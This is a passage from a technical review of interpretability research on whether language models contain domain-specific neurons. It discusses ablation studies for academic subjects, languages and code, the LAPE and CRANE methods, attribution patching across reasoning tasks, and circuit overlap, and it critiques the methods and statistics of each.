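| Biology | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 79 | 98 | 100 |
| Physics | 98 | 96 | 79 | 99 |
| Code | 99 | 98 | 96 | 78 |

The numbers on the diagonal are all close to 80 because the researchers stopped pruning at that point, so the other numbers are more informative. Removing enough neurons to lower the model's accuracy on biology by a fifth lowered it by only 4% on chemistry and 2% on physics. The texts for the three sciences came from the same source and probably have a similar format, so removing neurons that merely responded to the format would have substantially lowered accuracy on all three.

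This is some of the best evidence that a model uses partly different neurons for different academic subjects. But the neurons may mostly help the model predict technical vocabulary. A neuron that makes "enzyme" and "membrane" more likely would matter for predicting biology texts even if the model could reason about biology without it. Removing the biology neurons also lowered the model's score on college biology questions in MMLU to 75% of its original level, which suggests that these neurons affect more than word choice. However, MMLU has few questions per subject, and some scores changed implausibly. For example, removing the code neurons raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of the original.

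The label on a collection can also be misleading. Removing the neurons selected for PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, cut accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44%, while removing the neurons selected for the proceedings cut it only to 78%. The proceedings are in many languages, so if PhilPapers also contains non-English papers, many of the "philosophy" neurons may respond to those languages.

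Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in a Mistral model with random weights. Similar collections, such as two sets of medical papers, often shared selected neurons, and the pattern of overlaps resembled the one in the trained model. They see this as evidence that some specialised structure exists before training. A simpler explanation is that medical papers share words, and neurons with random weights respond similarly to similar words. Either way, two topics can appear to share neurons, or to have separate ones, in an untrained model.

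### A common test for languages and academic subjects

*Decodable But Not Detachable* compares the two kinds of domain, using the same method to choose neurons for both. Armstrong and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The first kind consisted of four groups of academic questions, on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second consisted of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

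The study chose neurons by domain share, the fraction of a neuron's average activation that falls on one domain. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on English, 0.2 on Spanish, 0.2 on Chinese and 1.4 on code. Its code share is 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.7. The study counts a neuron as strongly selective if its highest share is above 0.6, meaning its activation on that domain is more than 4.5 times its average on the other three.

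The researchers first excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation across all the domains. Like keystone neurons, these tend to matter for all text, so including them could make a set look specific to code when it is not. For each domain, the researchers then took the 2% of neurons with the highest share, about 9,200 in Mistral-7B, and set their activations to zero on every token.

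As a null baseline, they removed an equally large random set. For languages and code, they defined the damage that removing domain d′'s neurons does to domain d as

Δ(d′ → d) = loss on d without the neurons of d′ − loss on d without the random neurons

The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss rises by one nat, the probability given to the correct token is typically 2.7 times lower.

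For academic subjects, no neuron had a share above 0.6, and at least 99% had a share below 0.39, so they were less than twice as active on their preferred subject as on the others. For languages and code, 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold in Qwen, 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral.

For languages and code, removing a domain's own neurons harmed almost only that domain. It raised the domain's loss by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. On the other domains, the average damage was between −0.06 and 0.01 nats, so removing the selected neurons did about as much harm as removing random ones. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats, making the correct token about 5,000 times less probable. The same ablation raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats, which lowers the correct token's probability by about 1%.

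All three models show this double dissociation among several languages, which is strong evidence that each model has neurons that matter much more for one of these languages than for the others.

### How different the subjects really are

The contrast with academic subjects is less sharp than it first appears. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for subjects as flat, but removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, at least twice the average drop of 3 to 8 points on the other subjects. Part of the drop on other subjects came from the elementary-science neurons, whose removal harmed every subject.

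The two sets of results also use different measures. The language experiments measured loss, which can rise without limit, while the subject experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which cannot fall far below the level of guessing. A direct comparison would require measuring loss on texts about each subject. The Mistral 7B experiment with biology, chemistry and physics used next-token accuracy and found much more selective damage. It also used narrower subjects and compared each with general text instead of with the other subjects, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

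Both studies can reasonably be read as showing that some neurons are more useful for one academic subject than for another, but that no subject has neurons of its own. Removing thousands of neurons with slight preferences can selectively harm performance on one subject even if none of them is close to exclusive to it. Similarly, in the language results, the four sets together contain about 8% of a model's neurons, yet at most 1.14% have a share above 0.6, so most of the neurons removed were not strongly selective by the researchers' own standard.

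The sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of modules. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, and it was at most 0.3% for any two languages. But it was also below 0.2% for most pairs of subjects. Biomedicine and elementary science had the highest overlap of any two subjects, at 1.2 to 1.6%.

Most of these sets overlapped less than random sets would have. Two random sets that each contain 2% of the neurons have 0.04% of all neurons in common on average and together cover 3.96%, so the overlap is about 1% of the neurons they cover. Choosing neurons by share pushes the overlap lower, because a neuron's shares add up to 1 and a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. Sets chosen this way would be almost disjoint in any model, so only the damage from switching them off can show whether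 they matter.

The random baseline also has a weakness, because it matches the number of neurons but not their activity. Setting the neuron from the earlier example to zero removes seven times as much activation from code as from English. Doing the same to a random neuron that averages 0.5 on all text removes equal amounts from both. Some of the diagonal pattern therefore comes from how the researchers chose the neurons. A stricter baseline would remove neurons that are as active on code as the chosen ones but are also active on other text. If this harmed performance on code just as much, code would depend as heavily on shared neurons as on code-specific ones.

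Armstrong and colleagues used only one random set of neurons for each model and set size. They describe a single collection of 96 passages per language, so they may have chosen and tested neurons on the same text. Their preprint covers three models with at most seven billion parameters. Damage increased with model size, but each size came from a different developer, so something other than size could explain the trend. The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the share of the maximum damage caused by removing 2% of neurons, 94% in one place and 72% in another.

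### Code neurons and mathematical problems

The code neurons also mattered for mathematical word problems. Armstrong and colleagues gave each damaged model 150 problems from GSM8K, and the table shows the percentage each one solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
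| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The random ablation in Qwen, for example, probably did not make the model better at mathematics. Removing the code neurons has a much larger effect, which appears in all three models.

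Removing the English neurons from Qwen or Mistral had almost the same effect as removing random neurons, which is puzzling because the problems are in English. One possible reason is that the neurons respond to features of encyclopaedic writing, since the English sample came from Wikipedia. The code sample consisted of short programming tasks, which may resemble a word problem more closely than a Wikipedia article does. Separating language from genre would also require samples of English fiction, conversation and word problems.

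Removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by ten points more than removing random ones, but had little effect on the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much Chinese mathematics each model was trained on. They did not measure those amounts, and the explanation seems doubtful because Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was probably trained on at least as much Chinese mathematics as Llama.

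In the Mistral 7B follow-up, by contrast, removing code neurons lowered scores on elementary mathematics in MMLU by only 6%. A model can answer an MMLU question by choosing a letter, but it usually has to write out several steps to solve a GSM8K problem. The code neurons may therefore matter more for writing out a calculation correctly than for knowing mathematics.

### Language-specific neurons

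The main earlier method for finding the neurons of one language is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron has an activation above zero in texts from Wikipedia in several languages. They divided each neuron's frequencies by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated

LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k ln p′_k

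where p′_k is the result for language k. This is the entropy of the neuron's activity, which is low if most of the activity occurs in one or two languages. Take a neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 10% of French tokens and 10% of Spanish tokens. Dividing by the sum gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.74. A neuron that was equally active in all three languages would have an entropy of 1.10.

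A neuron that is active on 0.6% of Chinese tokens and 0.1% of French and Spanish tokens would also have an entropy of 0.74, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required them to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language, with a threshold of 51.5% for the largest LLaMA-2 model. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) cautions that the results depend heavily on such settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a "language-specific" neuron can also belong to several languages at once.

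LAPE identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in the largest LLaMA-2 model. Most languages had 5,000 to 6,200, but English had only 836. Chinese and Japanese had about a quarter of their neurons in common, probably because the two languages share many characters. Language-specific neurons clustered in the first few and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early ones translate the input into a representation shared by all languages, and that the late ones turn that representation back into words in the right language.

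Setting a language's neurons to zero mostly harmed predictions in that language. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the model's score in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were much harder to separate. The score in French fell to 2.50 when the French neurons were removed and to 2.57 when the Spanish neurons were removed.

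### A dispute about necessity

Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that LAPE finds neurons that are more active for one language without showing that the model depends on them. When they removed the neurons LAPE had picked from LLaMA-2 7B, the model's results on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese barely changed.

Their alternative, CRANE, chooses neurons by their contribution to the model's output. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. A neuron's portion is its relevance to that text. CRANE then looks for neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis in one language and a low kurtosis in the others:

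kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance to a text, μ is its average and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have relevance scores far from the average. It does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, so a neuron with a tiny contribution can have high kurtosis. It can also miss a neuron that makes the same large contribution to every Vietnamese text.

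Kurtosis therefore only suggests candidates, which Le and Li test by ablation. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
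| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Chinese, random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

LangSpec-F1 summarises each ablation in one number, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the drop in the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in another language. Recall is the drop in the target language divided by the original score. For Vietnamese, CRANE caused a drop of 14.9 points, and the largest drop elsewhere was 10.6 points, in English. Precision is therefore 14.9 / 25.5, or 0.58, and recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. LAPE scores zero because accuracy in Vietnamese rose slightly after its ablation.

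CRANE clearly found neurons that matter, but the evidence that they are specific to a language is weaker. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and CRANE's LangSpec-F1 for Chinese was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for random neurons. These results contradict the paper's claim that CRANE beat the random baseline in every setting.

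Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement about LAPE. Tang and colleagues tested how well a model writes and predicts a language, whereas answering a multiple-choice question mostly requires understanding it. LAPE may find neurons that control which language the model writes in. When Tang and colleagues raised the activation of such neurons to its usual level for the language of the question, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, but the quality of the answers improved only a little.

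This cannot be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also graded written answers. In the chat version of the smaller LLaMA-2 model, removing the Chinese neurons found by LAPE lowered the score for Chinese answers only from 6.8 to 6.7. Le and Li had found these neurons in the base model, before its chat training, but the result was no better there. The larger model may have more specialised neurons.

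Attempts to use language-specific neurons for training have also had disappointing results. *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, by Mondal, Sen and colleagues, adjusted these neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo to try to improve performance in languages with little training data, but found no consistent benefit.

Removing the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues identified had much larger effects than removing LAPE's, but this could also be partly because the neurons control the output language. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where a model selects its next word. If Mistral gave equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, its loss would be 10.4 nats. Removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats more than removing random ones did, so the damaged model probably predicted Chinese about as badly as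 uniform guessing would, or worse. A model that still understood the text could perform this badly if it gave very high probability to English words. Asking the damaged model questions in Chinese and letting it answer in English would test this.

### Unnatural activations

Setting neurons to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Chinese text normally activates many of the neurons that respond most to Chinese, so the model was never trained on Chinese text with all of them at zero. Later layers may then produce nonsense even if the zeroed neurons carried little information. For example, LLaMA2-7B kept working when its massive activations were replaced with their averages, but not when they were set to zero.

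Pochinkov and Schoots argue that zero is a natural value to set switched-off neurons to, because most neurons have activations close to zero most of the time. This argument is good for a neuron that is usually inactive, but weaker for thousands of neurons that would normally be active on the text in question.

A better response is to repeat the ablation with other replacement values. Setting each neuron to its average activation over all languages would keep the activations in a normal range. Setting it to its activation on a different Chinese text would preserve the information that the text is Chinese but remove anything specific to the passage. If the model predicted Chinese well after the second replacement but not after the first, the neurons would mainly be signalling the language of the text to later layers.

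### Compensation by other parts

When researchers remove part of a model, other parts can sometimes take over its function. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after each round of pruning partly because a "backup" component often appears once the first is removed. Scores from the intact model would not reveal the backup, because it was inactive or redundant there.

Compensation, like redundant copies of a module, makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. But it cannot easily explain a successful double dissociation, because it reduces damage rather than creating it. The best available remedy is to select neurons again after each round of ablation, as Pochinkov and Schoots did. This works only if the backup neurons respond to the topic strongly enough to be selected.

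The model may also respond differently instead of failing outright. After Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model used a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English to answer a question about climbing Mount Everest, and much of the content survived. A test that graded only the Chinese would have counted this as a loss of ability.

### Double dissociations without two modules

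Researchers traditionally treat a double dissociation as a sign of independent systems, as *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) does for speaking and singing. Plaut objected in 1995 that someone could pick such a pattern out of many random lesions. This objection hardly applies to Armstrong and colleagues, because they chose neurons by a fixed rule and found the pattern in every model. A second objection applies even to perfectly reliable results.

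*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) explains that a single process can in principle always account for a clean double dissociation between two regions and two conditions. Suppose that texts lie along a scale from unpredictable to repetitive, with prose near the unpredictable end and code near the repetitive end, and that different neurons respond most strongly at different points on it. Removing the neurons that respond most to repetitive text harms code and spares prose, and removing those that respond most to unpredictable text does the reverse. The model would show a double dissociation even though the scale has no boundary between one module and another.

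Testing more kinds of text could help distinguish separate prose and code modules from a single scale of repetitiveness. Legal forms and recipes would fall between prose and code on that scale. If switching off the code neurons harmed the model's performance on them by an intermediate amount, the single scale would explain the results better than two modules. If it harmed performance only on programs, no matter how repetitive the other texts were, a code module would be more likely.

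Languages need the same treatment, because Chinese and English differ in script as well as in grammar and vocabulary. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models and found that neurons were more specialised for languages with non-Latin scripts. Related languages shared some of their neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Serbian would make a useful test, since people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. If removing the neurons selected on Cyrillic Serbian harmed Russian more than Serbian in Latin letters, those neurons would be specialised for the script rather than the language.

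Single neurons may be the wrong parts to remove, and testing more conditions would not fix that. Saha and colleagues instead look for double dissociations between subspaces.

### Transistors for one video game

Even a selective and reproducible ablation may reveal little about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. They ran three video games on it and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. But these transistors carried out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that were not specific to any game, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the ablation that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

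Researchers could make a similar mistake with language models. If they had tested Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons only on English, Spanish, Chinese and code, the neurons would have looked like a module for code. The mathematics problems showed that these neurons do something that both programs and calculations require. Further tests might show that the model also needs them for chess notation, recipes or legal clauses.

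The best reply to this objection is that the part has been mislabelled, and that more tests can correct the label. Jonas and Kording's chip ran only three games, so a transistor that performed a general operation could easily look specific to one of them. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of kinds of text, including kinds not used to choose the neurons. They can also check whether the words that a neuron's output vector makes more likely fit its supposed function. Even if a set of neurons passed both tests, researchers would still have to work out what it computes, which ablation alone can't show.

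## Tracing which neurons each task depends on

In most ablation studies, researchers choose neurons by how active they are on a topic and only then test whether those neurons matter. They can also start from the model's answer and estimate how much it depends on each neuron. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han and three colleagues at MIT, did this for 46 tasks. Tasks that depended on the same neurons mostly involved the same broad kind of thinking, such as formal or social reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary language models develop specialised groups of neurons, although the groups correspond to kinds of thinking rather than topics.

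### Attribution patching on one pair of prompts

The method compares two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =", which should lead to 101, and "86 + 16 =", which should lead to 102. A neuron that helps the model reach 101 rather than 102 will differ in activity between the two prompts, while one that merely detects addition problems will be about equally active on both.

The most direct way to find such neurons is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "86 + 15 =", replaces one neuron's activation with its value on "86 + 16 =", and checks how far the model's preference shifts from 101 towards 102. The researcher then has to repeat this for every neuron, and the largest model in the study has 2.5 million. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

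1. Run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record each neuron's activation at the last token. Do the same for "86 + 16 =".
2. Measure the model's preference, m, as its score for 101 minus its score for 102. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities.
3. Calculate the gradient of m for each neuron, which is how fast m would rise if the neuron's activation increased slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients.
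4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations.

attribution of neuron i = (z_i on the original − z_i on the alternative) × ∂m/∂z_i

If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Swapping in the alternative activation should lower the model's preference for 101 by about 0.6. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not add without it.

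The score is an estimate because a gradient is the slope at one point, and a neuron's effect may not follow a straight line. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the original and 0 on the alternative, and later layers respond only to the part above 1. Swapping the activation lowers the signal by 1. The slope at the original is 1, which gives an estimated drop of 2, while the slope at the alternative is 0, which gives an estimated drop of 0. Redundancy also causes errors, because two neurons that can each produce the answer alone may both score zero.

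Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, consider the simple estimate often inaccurate, so they average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the average slope is 0.5, which gives the correct answer of 1. They caution that even this method is better at ranking parts of a model than at measuring the size of their effects.

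Han and colleagues used the simple version, which they note does nearly as well as the best methods on a standard benchmark. They mainly needed to rank the neurons, because they kept only the highest-scoring ones and then tested those by ablation.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The tasks belong to four domains, which correspond to networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

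- **Language** (8 tasks) covers grammar, the plurals of invented words and the names of categories.
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks) covers arithmetic, logic, and code and algorithms.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks) includes predicting whether an object will float or sink.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks) includes inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

"Language" here means competence in English, not the difference between English and Chinese. The match with brain networks is partly a hypothesis, because many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

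Each task has about 200 to 2,700 pairs of prompts. The researchers tested six chat models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They kept only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

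They then ablated the neurons found for one task and measured accuracy on another. For example, they could run the model on "132 − 129 =" but give the neurons found for addition the activations they have on "130 − 129 =". If those neurons encode the relevant number, the model should answer 1 instead of 3. Testing on a different task guards against a weakness of many ablation studies, which choose and test neurons on similar text.

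The table shows averages over the six models. Overlap is again the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
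| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The pattern appeared in every model, most clearly for language, whose neurons hardly affected any kind of reasoning. It was weakest for social reasoning. Neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as neurons from other social tasks did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

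The overall averages overstate the effect in most domains because formal reasoning, which has the most tasks, supplies 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally would reduce the average loss from 25.9 points to 19.1.

The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters by their overlaps, without telling it the domains. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The researchers chose the number four, so the result shows that their domains fit the overlaps well, but not that a model has exactly four domains.

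### How much the tasks share

Some published diagrams of these results rescale the overlaps to make them easier to read, but the averages and statistical tests use the unscaled values, which can be compared with chance. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so an overlap of 3.0% between tasks from different domains is about 60 times the chance level.

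For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6% of each set's neurons, and an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23%. Two tasks in the same domain thus share many more neurons than two tasks in different domains, but usually still less than a quarter of the neurons found for each task. The tasks in a domain seem to use partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than one common block.

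Random sets may also be too easy a comparison. Some neurons probably influence almost any answer, and attribution patching would tend to select them for every task. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most generally active neurons before choosing any. A similar exclusion here would show whether such neurons account for the sharing across domains.

The number of neurons the researchers select also affects how specific those neurons look. The next table shows the losses for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

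| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Anyone trying to remove only physical reasoning from a model would face a trade-off. The neurons most important to this ability are also the most specific to it, but changing only those leaves much of the ability intact. Changing 5% of the neurons harms physical reasoning far more, but performance in other domains then falls by over a third as much.

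### Misleading a neuron and removing it

Replacing neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt keeps them realistic, but it also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. This could mislead the model even if it could answer correctly without those neurons. Replacing the activations with their average, or with zero, is closer to removing the neurons. The researchers compared all three methods on the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain.

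| Domain | Alternative activations | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the neurons' activations were set to their average or to zero, the neurons still mattered more within their domain, since the average loss in other domains was below one point. But most of the large losses disappeared. The neurons evidently carry domain-specific information, yet the model can largely do without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. One would expect removing a module to have a larger effect.

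Removing more neurons did produce the contrast described earlier. The researchers set the top 5% of a domain's neurons to zero and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model made grammatical errors without its language neurons and drew wrong conclusions without its physical-reasoning neurons. This looks like a double dissociation, but one question can't show how reliable it is.

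### Templates, answers and meaning

Tasks in the same domain often share a template, so they could depend on the same neurons just because those neurons respond to the template. Comparing pairs of prompts partly solves this problem. Both prompts in a pair use the same template, so a neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation on both and scores zero.

However, a neuron that helps the model follow a template can still score highly. Seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two labelled examples, such as a surface that "absorbs" light and one that "reflects" it, and then ask for the label of a third. Three social tasks, on emotions, morality and appropriateness, also use two examples. Neurons that match a new case to one of two labels might therefore matter for all ten tasks. If so, these three social tasks should share more neurons with the physical tasks than with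 the other social tasks. The researchers do not report this comparison. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, which fits this idea but could have other explanations.

The altered word may also determine which step of a task the method finds. In one logic problem, U or W is true and U is false, and the model must choose which is right, "not W" or "W". In the alternative prompt, it must choose which is wrong. The model has to infer W in both cases, so neurons that perform the inference may be equally active on both prompts and score zero. The method would instead find neurons that respond to "right" and "wrong". Three of the four logic tasks have this design, and two physical tasks switch between words such as "easier" and "harder". The neurons found for these tasks may therefore do something simpler than the task names imply.

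Tasks could also share neurons because they have similar answers, since all the arithmetic tasks end in a number. But arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words use many of the same neurons, even though the model has to write different tokens. Most physical tasks also have different answers, such as "floats" or "melt", so neurons that produce particular words cannot easily explain their overlap.

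Han and colleagues tested whether the domains merely reflect similar meanings. They used four measures of similarity between tasks' prompts and repeated the clustering with each. The best measure used a model that turns sentences into vectors, but its clusters matched the four domains with a score of only 0.39. The others scored between 0.04 and 0.36. When the researchers controlled statistically for each measure, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap. The coefficient for shared domain was 0.14 with the sentence vectors and 0.38 to 0.47 with the simpler measures, so the richer measure of meaning explained more of the pattern. Vectors from the middle layers of the tested models would be a stricter control, because they capture context that the sentence vectors may miss.

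The researchers repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs but for fewer than 10% of pairs in each reasoning domain, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. They conclude that the pattern depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks and not only on the prompts.

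However, GPT-2 is an imperfect control. It has only 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% contains just 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. The model also barely distinguished the two versions of a reasoning problem, so its scores would have been unreliable regardless of how its neurons were organised. The supplement calls the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, but GPT-2's standardised effect size was 0.37, about half the lowest value among the large models, 0.68. Testing a large model on problems it understands but gets wrong would be more informative.

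### Earlier searches for a language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier adapted a method from brain imaging to look for a language network in models. They showed models ordinary sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the units whose activations differed most significantly between the two. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating these units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

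Hanna and colleagues doubt that the experiment found a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and a method that looks for large differences is likely to pick them. Setting such units to zero could damage almost any ability. To help settle this, researchers could test whether setting the selected units to zero spares abilities other than language, and whether doing the same to other units with large activations causes similar damage.

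Their own study looked for circuits in five models with two to eight billion parameters. It compared tasks that mainly require correct English, such as choosing "is" or "are", with tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a capital city or remembering which box contains an apple. They traced the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, and kept adding the most important ones until the circuit was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness is

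F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the intact model's score on the task, m_C is its score when everything outside the circuit receives activations from the alternative prompt, and m_0 is its score when the whole model does. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance. This is a test of sufficiency, which Han and colleagues did not carry out.

Circuits for correct English overlapped only slightly more with one another (median 15%) than with circuits for knowledge or reasoning (median 11%). If the models had a language network, the difference should have been much larger. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, so much of the overlap came from parts that every task used.

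The results were more favourable when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks that require correct English and 0.14 between two that require knowledge or reasoning. Between tasks from different groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The groups are therefore distinct, but even within a group, a circuit typically reproduces little of the model's performance on another task.

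Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation, perhaps partly because of which parts of the model they studied. An entire feed-forward layer can belong to every circuit even if different tasks use different neurons inside it. Hanna and colleagues also ran a finer analysis of what they call neurons, but these are coordinates of a component's output, which training is less likely to align with a single function. The two studies also used different tasks and model sizes, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

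### Reuse between related operations

Overlap can come from a step that several tasks share, which is easier to see in a small model than in large ones. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. For each operation, they looked for the smallest set of activations that could still perform it after they replaced every other activation with its average. They first checked the method on transformers built by hand to contain known circuits, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

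The circuit for copying was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the other circuits. The circuits for repeating a string, or for swapping its first and last symbols, could also copy strings well, but the copying circuit could not perform those tasks. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 across all the output, but only 0.01 on the symbols where swapping and copying give different results.

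Most circuits overlapped by 20 to 30%. Some of this overlap may be due to chance, because the largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 24%. Circuits with high overlap were not always interchangeable. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting symbols overlapped by 36 to 42%, yet they did comparatively badly on other operations.

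Mondorf and colleagues sometimes created a new ability by combining two circuits. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could copy a string and then repeat its last symbol, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. Large models might reuse parts in a similar way, which would help explain why tasks in different domains share far more neurons than would be expected by chance. However, the experiment covered only one small model and ten artificial operations.

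### Skills spread across weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) examined three models of the Llama 2 type, each with about seven billion parameters, and found little match between human categories of skill and the models' parts. They use "module" to mean a structural part, such as a weight matrix in an attention layer.

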